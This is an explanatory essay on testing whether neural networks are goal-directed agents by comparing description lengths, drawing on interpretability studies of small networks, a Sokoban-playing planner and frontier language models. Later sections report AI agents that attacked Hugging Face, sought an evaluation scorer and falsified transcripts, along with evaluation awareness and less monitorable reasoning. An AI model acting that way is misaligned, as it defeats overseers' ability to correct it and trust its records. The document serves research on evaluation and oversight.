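The five neurons match their descriptions only approximately, and the errors grow as the neurons become more complex. A formal proof has to bound such errors. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on an algorithmic task and proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. According to a summary by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the longest proof checks every input and gives the tightest bound, while the shortest shows only that accuracy is at least 0 percent. Proofs between these extremes use some of the network's structure, and shorter ones give looser bounds. A proof must allow for the worst possible interaction between parts of the network, even where the parts hardly affect each other. ARC therefore prefers estimates that assume there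 is no interaction until someone points one out. For the same transformer, these estimates came with no guarantee but were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

Entrants in ARC's open challenge have to make this kind of estimate for the 432-weight network, using its weights to estimate its accuracy at least as precisely as random sampling would with the same amount of computation. ARC regards doing this as easier than giving a complete explanation, but would still call it a major breakthrough.

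Two readers worked on the problem in the online discussion of *AlgZoo*. One closely fitted the activations of four neurons with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared, but had not looked at ten other neurons. The other, Keane, sorted the neurons into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons", and used the fact that the whole calculation becomes linear once one knows which neurons are at zero at each step. ARC replied that an estimate would have to use regularities deduced from the weights, whereas these were partly observed by running the network. Keane posted further work but was unsure whether it met the requirements.

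No solution seems to have appeared since. The main 2026 result from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is about untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates the averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of a random network's activations layer by layer. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its estimates of the average output beat sampling over a very wide range of compute budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd also used random networks in a contest with $100,000 in prizes, because methods for trained ones are, in AIcrowd's words, "remarkably hard". In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC says it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem involving learned structure.

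Some networks may also have short descriptions that nobody can find by studying the weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible amount of computation could extract more from its code than from running it. If training scrambled a network this thoroughly, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to record structure as it forms during training. It also suggests describing a network such as AlphaZero by a series of programs, starting with the short, slow training recipe, followed by longer, faster ones. Such a series might fill the gap between the recipe and the weights.

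ARC's plan assumes that every surprising computation has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the computation. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the group's executive director considers the first assumption very likely to be true and the second less likely than not. The director estimates about a 10 percent chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

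### Splitting a language model into parts

Other researchers accept incomplete descriptions so that they can study much larger networks. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices that each detect one pattern in the input and add one pattern to the output. A second network predicts which of these parts matter for a given token. Training keeps the number of parts that matter low and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when the other parts are weakened or removed in any combination. It includes an automated search for the combinations that change the output most.

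The adversary is there to stop the method from creating a separate part for every training example. Such parts would amount to a giant lookup table, which would reproduce all the outputs but have nothing to do with how the model works.

The model ended up with about 10,000 active parts and uses an average of 205 per token. The table shows how well it predicts text when some parts are missing. The last column gives the share of the original training the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

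| Parts in use | Loss (nats per token) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, plus the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Mainly or only the important parts | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8 to 12% |

With little more than the important parts, encoding a text takes 0.33 to 0.45 bits more per token, which undoes about nine tenths of the training. Using the supposedly unimportant parts, the adversary changed the model's predictions by 0.83 nats on average after 20 steps of searching and by 40 nats after 320 steps, at which point they had nothing in common with the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues don't aim for complete robustness, because an adversary can always exploit some random interference, but they think much more robustness is achievable.

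The decomposition is also not clearly shorter than the matrices it replaces. Each part consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so 10,000 parts take between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the matrices. But a person can often interpret the parts, and the researchers used them to trace how the model closes brackets and chooses between "his" and "her". They acknowledge that a short list of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, and that they have not yet explained how the parts interact at the model's nonlinear steps.

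### Training networks that are easier to describe

One can also train a network to be simple from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, all choices between two continuations, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15. If the loss is in nats, the right answer still has a typical probability of 86 percent. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance.

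One circuit with only nine connections decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. An early layer detects opening quotation marks and identifies their type. A later layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. If it takes 11 bits to name each end of a connection and 8 bits to give its weight, describing the whole circuit takes about 270 bits. The rule "close the string with the mark that opened it" would be much shorter in almost any programming language, just as "always TRUE" was shorter than the explanation of ARC's circuit.

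The longer description is useful when the network makes mistakes. In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested inside another. Gao and colleagues found that it estimates the depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made it close too many. The simple rule "close as many brackets as are open" would not have predicted either error. The dilution also affected ordinary models of similar ability.

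These circuits cover very little of what the models do. Gao and colleagues worked out three by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Even in the bracket task, they left out components with more than 1,200 connections to the rest of the network. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the coverage by examining weights one at a time. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained this way, far more than in ordinary models, but this does not yet explain what thousands of them do together.

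Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to ever produce a frontier model. They say capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case better methods would not help.

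To explain existing models, they trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with connections that translate between the two networks' activations. When they changed the sparse network's signal for which quotation mark to use, the ordinary network became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment with a different signal had a weaker effect. They suggest training such a sparse network only on a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception or goal-seeking. This would leave most of the model unexplained, but an agency test may need only the part that selects actions. That part is easier to isolate in a network that only plays a game, such as the puzzle game Sokoban.

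## A Sokoban-playing network that plans

In Sokoban, a player moves around a small walled grid and tries to push four boxes onto four target squares. The player can push a box but can't pull one, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Researchers often use the game to test planning programs because a mistake may not matter until many moves later.

In 2019 Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), to play Sokoban. They gave it no planner and no model of the game's rules, and training only adjusted its weights to earn more reward. The network rivalled programs with a built-in planner, and it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. This looked like planning, but a large collection of reflexes might also have produced it. Two groups have since trained their own copies and examined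 how they work internally.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a copy with 1,285,125 weights. Before each move, three layers process the board three times. The layers' memory includes 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. In training, the network received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box on a target, and lost 0.1 for every step. It solves 99.3 percent of ordinary test levels, 76.6 percent of medium ones and 42.8 percent of hard ones.

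### Reading the plan from the network's memory

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To find plans, they trained linear probes on their own copy of the network. One probe predicted, for each square, whether the player would push a box off it later in the level, and in which direction. They scored the probes by F1, which penalizes both missed and false predictions and is 1 for a perfect probe. The best probe used one layer's memory of a patch of nine squares and scored 0.93 to 0.94 for each direction. A probe given only the contents of the same nine squares scored 0.40 to 0.42.

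The plan is a map of future moves and doesn't seem to be an ordered list. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the player's action a given number of steps ahead, and these did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw board.

They then changed the player's plan in 200 levels built for this test, where it could take a short or a long route to the boxes. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The player then took the long route and solved the level in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34 percent for random vectors of similar size. Similar changes to a box's route worked in 56 to 81 percent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random vectors. This is stronger evidence than Arghal and colleagues had for their language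 model, where changing a single layer never altered the chosen move.

The network drew routes from boxes to targets even on boards without a player, although it sometimes lost them later. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route during play, the plan changed to go around it. When they opened a shorter route by removing a wall, the plan changed in only some levels.

### How the network builds a route

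Probes show that a plan exists but not how the network makes it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that individual channels store the plan directly. In a channel for "box right", for example, a strong signal on a square means that a box there will be pushed right. Of the 96 channels, the paper classes 59 as path channels: 20 for boxes, 10 for the player and 29 that combine several directions. Some hold moves up to about 10 steps ahead and others hold moves 10 to 50 steps ahead, so the network can store two different pushes on the same square for different times.

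The network builds a route as follows:

1. Filters that detect boxes, targets and the player start short pieces of path next to them.
2. Other filters copy the signal to the neighbouring square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The filters for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue.
3. Walls and targets add negative signals, which stop the path from running through them.
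4. If a path reaches a dead end, the same filters carry the negative signal back along it. This weakens the path until an alternative can take over.
5. Where two paths would push a box in different directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.

A few other channels extract the player's next move from the finished plan. After the move, the new positions of the player and boxes cancel the part of the plan already done.

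The researchers tested this account by changing the parts it describes.

| Change to the network | Result |
|---|---|
| Erase what the 59 path channels carry over from earlier steps | Solve rate falls by 57.6% |
| Erase the same for 37 randomly chosen path channels | Solve rate falls by 41.3% |
| Erase the same for the 37 other channels | Solve rate falls by 10.5% |
| Rewrite box channels to call for a different move | The player makes that move in 86.3% of cases |
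| Rewrite next-action channels in the same way | The player makes that move in about 99% of cases |
| Turn the negative signal at a dead end positive | The path survives in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones |

In a level with two equally good routes, removing the filters through which the directions suppress each other left both routes active. Four other copies of the network, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kinds of channels and filters.

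### What extra thinking time does

A thinking step shows the network the same board again without carrying out its move. Six thinking steps raise its success rate from 76.6 to 81.3 percent on medium levels and from 42.8 to 49.7 percent on hard ones. They help because each filter moves a signal by only one square, so the network needs several rounds to complete a long route. Until then, it may make a push that the full route would have ruled out.

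Bush and colleagues tested this with levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor containing another box and target. The network solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three thinking steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. Similarly, *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports that networks with a memory do best in Sokoban with two to four layers, while those without one benefit from more.

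The network has also learned to give itself more time to plan. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 cases in which the player walked in a circle without touching a box, mostly near the start of a level. The plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and forcing the network to take six thinking steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. An agent account that assumes a perfect planner would have to treat at least one move in every circle as a mistake. At 3.3 bits per mistake, that adds about 45,000 bits. An account in which the planner needs time could predict some of these moves.

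### What the mechanical account leaves out

The description is far more complete than any available for a large language model, but it doesn't cover the whole network. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they don't know how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The filters match the description on average, but many individual filters look different from it.

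Nobody has written the five steps as a separate program and counted how many of the network's moves it predicts, which is the most important measurement for a description-length test. The published interventions show that the parts do what the description says, but the description could still get many moves wrong.

### An illustrative count in bits

The following estimate is only illustrative, because most of its numbers are guesses. The weight file takes 41 million bits at 32 bits per weight. Qiu and colleagues described some language models at 1 bit per weight. If a code could do the same for this network, the description would take 1.3 million bits.

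Suppose the mechanical account takes 12 bits to label each channel, including its sign and a small shift in position that many channels have. Suppose its program consists of seven rules of 300 bits each (one for each of the five steps, one for reading off the move and one for updating the plan) and 50 signal strengths of 8 bits each. In the agent account, the sentence "it tries to put every box on a target" has 37 characters, or 296 bits at 8 bits each. The rules of the game might take another 1,000 bits and a planner 2,000.

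| Account | Bits |
|---|---|
| Weight file | 41,000,000 |
| Weights at 1 bit each | 1,300,000 |
| Mechanical account, with channel labels | 3,650 |
| Mechanical account, without channel labels | 2,500 |
| Goal, rules of the game and planner | 3,300 |
| Goal alone | 300 |

The channel labels, which show where each part is in the network, make the mechanical account slightly longer than the agent account (the goal and its planner). A test that scores only behaviour doesn't need the labels, and without them the mechanical account is the shorter of the two. Even with the labels, it may predict the network's moves better. If it predicted 80 percent of moves and the agent account 70 percent, it would save about 0.32 bits per move and give a shorter total description after about 1,100 moves, or fewer than 40 levels of 30 moves each. The network's weights, even at 1 bit each, would give a shorter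 total than the mechanical account only after about 1.2 million moves.

These figures would change a lot if the account had to match the network closely. Correcting 1 percent of the weights individually, using 20 bits to identify each weight and 8 to set its value, would add about 360,000 bits.

### When the shortest device account contains a goal

In this example the device account wins, although it describes a planner. It includes the targets as the places where boxes should end up, a model of how boxes move, and a search for routes. The device and agent hypotheses are therefore no longer alternatives. The same problem arises with device languages that can express a search, except that here the search was found by studying a trained network.

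Running the weight file runs the planner, so even the weight file is not an alternative to planning. If the sentence about boxes gives a much shorter description than the weight file, this shows only that the weights are a long way to write down what the network does.

Knowing the mechanism also helps to state the goal more precisely. The training reward favoured short solutions, so an observer might add "in as few steps as possible" to the sentence. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by placing two partly finished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each had two squares left to complete, the network selected the longer route. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, it selected the shorter. It seems to select whichever route connects first, which in normal play is usually the shorter one.

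### Behavioural and mechanistic goal-directedness

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a forum post, distinguishes two meanings of "goal-directed". A system is behaviourally goal-directed if describing it in terms of a goal helps predict what it does, and mechanistically goal-directed if such a description helps predict its internal structure, roughly because one can separate the system into a goal and a process that pursues it.

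The post explains the difference using two kinds of machine. A deterministic automaton has exactly one next state for each input, while a nondeterministic one may have several. Any nondeterministic automaton can be converted into a deterministic one with the same behaviour, but the new machine may need exponentially more states. For example, a machine with 20 states may become one with up to about a million. The post therefore calls a machine behaviourally nondeterministic to the extent that a nondeterministic automaton is the simpler description of its behaviour, regardless of how it works internally. The description-length tests in the earlier sections are behavioural in this sense.

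The post conjectures that behaviourally goal-directed systems will also be mechanistically goal-directed, given conditions such as complicated goals and varied environments. It leaves open how much planning a system could replace with stored rules of thumb. The Sokoban network is one case that fits the conjecture, though not perfectly. The same filters recognise a target and start a path to it, so the network's goal isn't stored separately from its search. The published interventions changed its routes, but none gave it a different goal.

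### Whether the test should report "agent"

The case for reporting "agent" is that every agent has some mechanism, so finding it shouldn't change the result to "device". If it did, the label would only reflect the observer's ignorance, and progress in interpretability would gradually leave nothing classified as an agent. The label is also useful for prediction. An observer who knows only that the network tries to get boxes onto targets can predict that it will look for another route when a wall appears, and that it will still make plans when there are five or six boxes. Both predictions are correct, although training included neither situation.

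However, knowing the network's mechanism helps predict failures that describing it as a planner would miss. On boards larger than those used in training, signals fade as a path gets longer, so the network fails on simple zigzag corridors once the board reaches 16 by 16, no matter how long it computes. Any ordinary planner would solve them. Strengthening the relevant filters by a factor of 1.2 let the network solve such levels up to 25 by 25, and nobody could have worked out this repair from the goal. A commenter on the post expected this, suggesting that a simple model of the optimisation process can eventually predict a system better than its goal does.

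The label also depends on what counts as a search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network does not search, because they found no sign that it compares the values of several plans. In 2025, after finding competing paths, they called it a mesa-optimizer, a system that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. The strength of a path resembles a value, but the choice of the 13-square route shows that it doesn't measure expected reward. Someone who requires an explicit comparison of expected rewards could deny that this is a search, even if they agreed about every filter.

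The argument for "agent" is right about the classification, but readers also need to know the mechanism. A test should classify a system by what its shortest account contains, whichever list that account came from. The test report should include that account and, as with ROTE's programs, the length of the shortest account that has neither a goal nor a search. For the Sokoban network, this second account would be a set of reflexes that predicts the player's moves about as well as the planner does. Nobody seems to have tried to write one.

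## What the test would require on a frontier model

The Sokoban network has 1.3 million weights and performs one task. A frontier language model has far more weights, and it writes code, answers questions and operates software, usually for a purpose stated in the prompt. Nobody seems to have run a description-length test of agency on such a model, but we can work out much of what the test would require with simple arithmetic.

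### How much a log can pay for

A plain list of *N* actions with *A* options each takes at most *N* log₂ *A* bits. A hypothesis longer than this can't shorten the description, however well it predicts. For a million choices among ten options, such as which tool an AI agent uses next, the limit is about 3.3 million bits.

Developers rarely publish the sizes of their strongest models. GPT-OSS-20B, the open-weight model used in the text gridworlds, has about 20 billion weights, which take up 80 billion bits at 4 bits each. A model with a trillion weights would take up 4 trillion bits at the same precision. Even the GPT-OSS-20B file is 24,000 times as long as the log.

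Any goal account, even an absurd one, is shorter than a weight file of this length. An observer might propose that the model wants the number of files on the computer to be prime. If this goal doesn't help predict the model's choices, the observer can treat all ten options as equally likely, and the account takes 3.3 million bits plus a few hundred for the goal. That is still almost 80 billion bits shorter than the weight file, and the plain list is slightly shorter still.

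A much longer log reverses the result but doesn't make it more meaningful, because a comparison with the raw weights mainly measures the log's length. Suppose a good goal account leaves 1.8 bits per choice unexplained, while running the weights leaves 0.5 because the model chooses with some randomness. The weight file then gives the shorter description after about 60 billion choices, or 15 billion if the weights can be compressed to 1 bit each.

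A useful device has to fit into the 3.3 million bits. That allows a program of about 415 kilobytes or a network of 830,000 weights at 4 bits each, and less if some of the randomness in the choices is irreducible. A complete mechanical description is not feasible, since the largest AlgZoo network that ARC more or less understands has 32 weights. Even a list of neuron labels would be too long, because labeling a million neurons at 200 bits each takes 200 million bits. That leaves tables, short programs and small networks.

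### Charging for the world model and the planner

A description of a language model's goal might fill a page. At 3,000 characters of 8 bits each, it would take 24,000 bits, which would be offset over a million choices if knowing the goal saved 0.024 bits per choice. But the observer also needs a way to predict the model's choices from the goal. Predicting the next command from "fix this bug without breaking other features" requires programming knowledge and the ability to work out what to do next. For open-ended work, the obvious candidate for making these predictions is another language model, which may be as large as the one under test.

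The result then depends on which accounts' description lengths include that second model. In the following made-up case, the log has a million ten-way choices and the second model has 20 billion weights. The goal account predicts 70 percent of the choices. A 200,000-bit program that mentions no goal predicts 60 percent. In the last row, the device account is also allowed to use the second model, along with a page about the tested model's habits, and predicts 69 percent.

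| Treatment of the second model | Goal account (bits) | Device account (bits) | Shorter account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free for the goal account only | 1.86 million | 2.44 million | Goal, by 580,000 |
| Charged to the goal account | 80 billion | 2.44 million | Device, by 80 billion |
| Shared by both accounts | 1.86 million | 1.90 million | Goal, by 44,000 |

Giving the planner only to the goal account, without counting its length, repeats the bias of the gridworld tests. If all 80 billion bits of the planner are counted, the goal account can't win on any log of realistic size, because it would need about 200 billion choices to make up for them. Giving the planner to both accounts is the fairest option, because both then include the same information about the world. The goal account's lead is smaller in that case, and all of it comes from one percentage point of accuracy.

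Sharing also brings back the wrapper argument. A language model that reads the earlier actions can infer the goal and use it to predict later ones, even though the device account doesn't include one. Stating the goal then saves only the extra bits needed to encode the actions before the model infers it.

An observer can at least measure what the goal contributes by encoding the log three times with the same predictor, once with the page about the goal, once with an equally long page about a different goal, and once with no page. The run without a page also shows how much of the accuracy comes from the predictor's resemblance to the system, since two language models that learned from similar text probably share many habits. The difference between the runs measures how much knowing the goal helps a predictor that already knows the world, but it doesn't classify the system as an agent or a device.

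### Prompts, personas and detected tests

"Do what the prompt asks" takes 184 bits and covers millions of tasks, so it is probably the best short goal for most logs of a language model. The prompt's length should not count toward either account, just as the map's length does not count in the text gridworlds. The remaining task is to find a goal that no prompt mentions, like GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to useless keys.

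Such a goal is detectable only where it and the prompt lead to different actions. If this happens in one choice out of 1,000, and including the goal in the description saves 2 bits each time, a million choices save 2,000 bits. That is enough to offset the length of a goal stated in a sentence or two, but not one that takes a page. An observer who designs situations in which the goal and the prompt conflict will get the same evidence from a much shorter log.

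One model may also have several sets of goals. Developers try to give it a stable character, and Anthropic's *Alignment* page on its alignment team describes research on an ideal "assistant" persona, but users can ask for other characters. If a model had eight personas with a page of goals each, the goals would take 192,000 bits, and naming the persona in each of 10,000 conversations would take up to 30,000 more. With 100 choices per conversation, the eight personas would have to save about 0.2 bits per choice more than a single goal does. The device account should also be allowed to switch between programs, which it could not do in the 2018 gridworld.

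A further problem is that the model may be able to recognise the test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this ability, called evaluation awareness, as one reason why outside tests of finished models are insufficient. Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* uses Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a case study.

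A description-length test handles badly the possibility that a model behaves differently when it isn't being tested. If the log contains only tests, "it wants to help" and "it wants to help during tests and something else otherwise" give the same predictions. If the exception takes 300 bits to describe, the first account wins by 300 bits, which normally means odds of 2³⁰⁰ to 1. That lead comes entirely from the preference for short descriptions, because the log contains no evidence about which account is true.

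The Alignment Research Center has a rule against this kind of inference. It never assumes that a model's unseen behaviour resembles its observed behaviour, because training has optimised the weights to produce behaviour that looks good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. An observer can reduce the problem by scoring logs of ordinary use separately from logs of tests. If assuming a goal saves 0.4 bits per choice in tests but only 0.1 in ordinary use, the goal doesn't describe the model's behaviour in general.

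### The limits of inferring goals from behaviour

Even when a model doesn't recognise tests, its behaviour may fit more than one combination of beliefs and goals. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study a system that has an internal causal model of the world and picks the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. An observer sees the system's decisions, the circumstances and the results. In most of the paper, the observer also knows the system's goal but not its beliefs. The system's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the training environment, and the observer tries to predict its decisions in a different environment.

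In their example, an AI system picks one of two treatments, 0 or 1, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Blood pressure has two levels, and 40 percent of patients are at level 1. The system then has to treat patients who take a second drug that puts everyone at level 1. Two causal models fit everything the observer has seen. Under one, treatment 1 would help 80 percent of the new patients and treatment 0 only 20 percent. Under the other, treatment 0 would help 80 percent and treatment 1 only 40 percent. The observer can't tell which model the system has learned, so can't predict its choice.

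The uncertainty comes from the patients who are normally at level 0, because nobody has seen how they respond at level 1. Among the 40 percent normally at level 1, treatment 1 helps everyone and treatment 0 helps half, which gives treatment 1 an advantage of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 when averaged over the whole population. If the remaining 60 percent all did better with treatment 0, the total would be 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If they all did better with treatment 1, the total would be 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The observer can rule out treatment 0 only when the lower total is above zero, as it would be if 90 percent of the training patients had been at level 1 and responded in the same way, since 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35.

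Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. Roughly, an observer can rule out some decisions if the new circumstances were common enough in training. If the system detects that something has changed but nobody can specify how, the observer can't rule out any decisions.

Inference is even harder when the system's own goal is hidden. Without an assumption about how that goal relates to the measured one, we cannot infer anything about the system's decisions elsewhere from its behaviour in training. An assumption helps slightly. If a good result on the measured goal means a good result on the system's own goal at least 90 percent of the time, the lowest possible advantage rises from −1 to −0.64 for treatment 1 and to −0.82 for treatment 0. Observing the system in several environments or knowing part of its causal structure also narrows the range.

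These bounds allow every causal model that fits the data, however contrived. A description-length test favors short models, so it can predict more. This preference doesn't help in the medical example, because the two causal models are about equally long. Even where it helps, it is an assumption about the system that can't be confirmed from the log.

Arghal and colleagues mention a more hopeful result from inverse reinforcement learning. In principle, experiments can identify an agent's goal if the observer designs the environments and the agent behaves optimally and generalises perfectly, among other conditions. They think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

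### Four versions that researchers could run

The following designs avoid at least some of these problems. The amounts are rough estimates based on 1,000 tokens of reasoning per choice and a tested model with 20 billion weights that needs two operations per weight for each token.

| Design | Data | Access | Computation | What a lead for the goal would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow task | 45,000 moves | Permission to run the model | 2 × 10¹⁸ operations | The goal beats the listed devices on this task |
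| Small imitator network as the device | 1 million choices | Logs, and permission to train on them | 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, given the log | The goal beats what such a network learns from the log |
| AI-written programs and goals | 1 million choices | Logs and a strong coding model | About $50,000 | The goal beats the best device found |
| Two checkpoints, one fixed code | 3,200 conversations from each | Both checkpoints | 3 × 10¹⁹ operations | The goal fits one checkpoint better than the other |

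For a test on one narrow task, Arghal and colleagues' 3,000 gridworld trajectories would supply about 45,000 moves if they averaged 15 each. Listing those moves at two bits each takes 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes, so both accounts would have to be well under that length. A gridworld planner easily fits, which removes the dispute about which account's length should include it. The test would also need repeated runs. Once the model has written out its reasoning, it puts almost all the probability on a single move, so Arghal and colleagues had to estimate the probabilities of moves from ten runs per grid. If the goal account turned out shorter, that would not justify any conclusion about the same model when it writes software.

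**A small imitator.** The device account is the prequential code of a network that learns to imitate the tested model. The estimate in the table assumes 100 million weights, one pass through the log and 500 tokens of context per choice. The imitator might learn to plan, but on a grid the observer can make planning difficult by limiting the imitator to a few layers. In the Sokoban network, each filter moved a signal by one square, so three of these layers, used once, can only react to what is within three squares. The observer can then add layers and record how many bits each one saves. If a shallow imitator compresses the log as well as the goal account does, explaining the log does not require a planner. The depth limit would be harder to interpret for text, which has no comparable measure of distance.

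**Programs and goals written by AI.** A strong coding model looks for the best device and the best goal, with the same number of attempts for each. One long run in Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark cost $251, so 100 such runs for the device and 100 for the goal would cost about $50,000. Ideally, the coding model would come from a different developer than the tested model, since closely related models could overlook the same explanation. If the goal wins, the result is provisional, because someone could later find a device that beats it.

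**Two checkpoints under one code.** Checkpoints are versions of a model saved during training. If the observer scores two of them with the same goals, devices and planner, the fixed parts of the description add the same length to both scores and cancel when the scores are compared. This is the only design in which a huge planner's length doesn't matter.

The number of independent conversations limits the test's precision. Suppose that the goal saves an average of 0.30 bits per choice for the earlier checkpoint and 0.45 for the later one, with a standard deviation of about 2 bits across choices. With 10,000 independent choices from each checkpoint, the difference of 0.15 bits would be about five standard errors. But if each conversation contains 100 choices that all tend to go the same way, 10,000 choices give only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the difference could easily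 be due to chance. In that worst case, the observer would need about 3,200 conversations from each checkpoint to reach three standard errors.

Ability is also a confounder, because a later checkpoint that makes fewer mistakes will better fit any account that assumes a competent planner, even if its goals haven't changed. The planner should therefore include each checkpoint's error rate on simple subtasks, as Everitt and colleagues' method would allow.

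### Who has the access

Anyone can run an open-weight model on a narrow task, but comparing a frontier model's checkpoints requires access from inside the company, which a few outsiders now have. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR was getting much the same access as its own staff. The team's six members have workspace, company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

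In the summer, after its AI agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI gave outside researchers a different kind of access. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and let the researchers query its models at unusually high rates.

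Access doesn't guarantee that anyone else can check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. OpenAI limited METR to publishing thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred.

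Redactions would be a bigger problem for a description-length test than for an ordinary risk assessment, because the test's result holds only for the codes and lists it uses. A test that counts computation or training toward its totals would need information about them, which Anthropic considers commercially sensitive. The evaluators could publish the goals, devices and totals but keep the log private, and a second group with access to the log could repeat the count.

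The companies that build frontier models are unlikely to produce full mechanical descriptions of them soon. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete understanding of how networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Both changes make a complete, short device account of a frontier model less likely. Narrower tools may still help, for example by detecting when a model has recognised a test.

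### How investigators judge motives today

Investigators already attribute goals to AI agents without measuring description length. In July 2026, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could study the propensities of AI systems after an incident. The Decoder reported that the agents' "motives" would be among the central questions.

In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, the researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. This was too much to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and used about $400,000 in model credits. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to communicate took part in the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation's automated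 scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

A description-length test could check such a conclusion by comparing the two goals. Both accounts would use the same planner, so its length would cancel out. If each of the 700 agents made ten decisions on which the goals disagree, and the better goal gave each chosen action twice the probability, that goal would encode the actions in 7,000 fewer bits. The comparison would show which goal fits better, but not whether a device fits better than either.

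The incident also shows two problems with using real logs. First, the agents' decisions were not independent. One agent handed out tasks that others passed on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen trajectories included tasks that originated with it, so the 7,000 bits might reflect a handful of decisions that hundreds of agents copied. Second, the records weren't fully reliable. The agents had looked for ways to falsify them, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. A test would have to use logs that the agents can't edit.

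One large advantage of written reasoning over bit counts is that a single sentence in which an agent explains its actions can distinguish two goals that imply the same actions. However, this evidence may be getting weaker. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

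### The case for trying

If models write down less of their reasoning, investigators will have to rely more on the models' behaviour, and they will need a way to choose between explanations of it. At present they can propose a motive after reading the transcripts, with no penalty for tailoring it to the incident. Counting bits penalises such tailoring, and it also requires investigators to state the rival explanation and accept that it may prove better.

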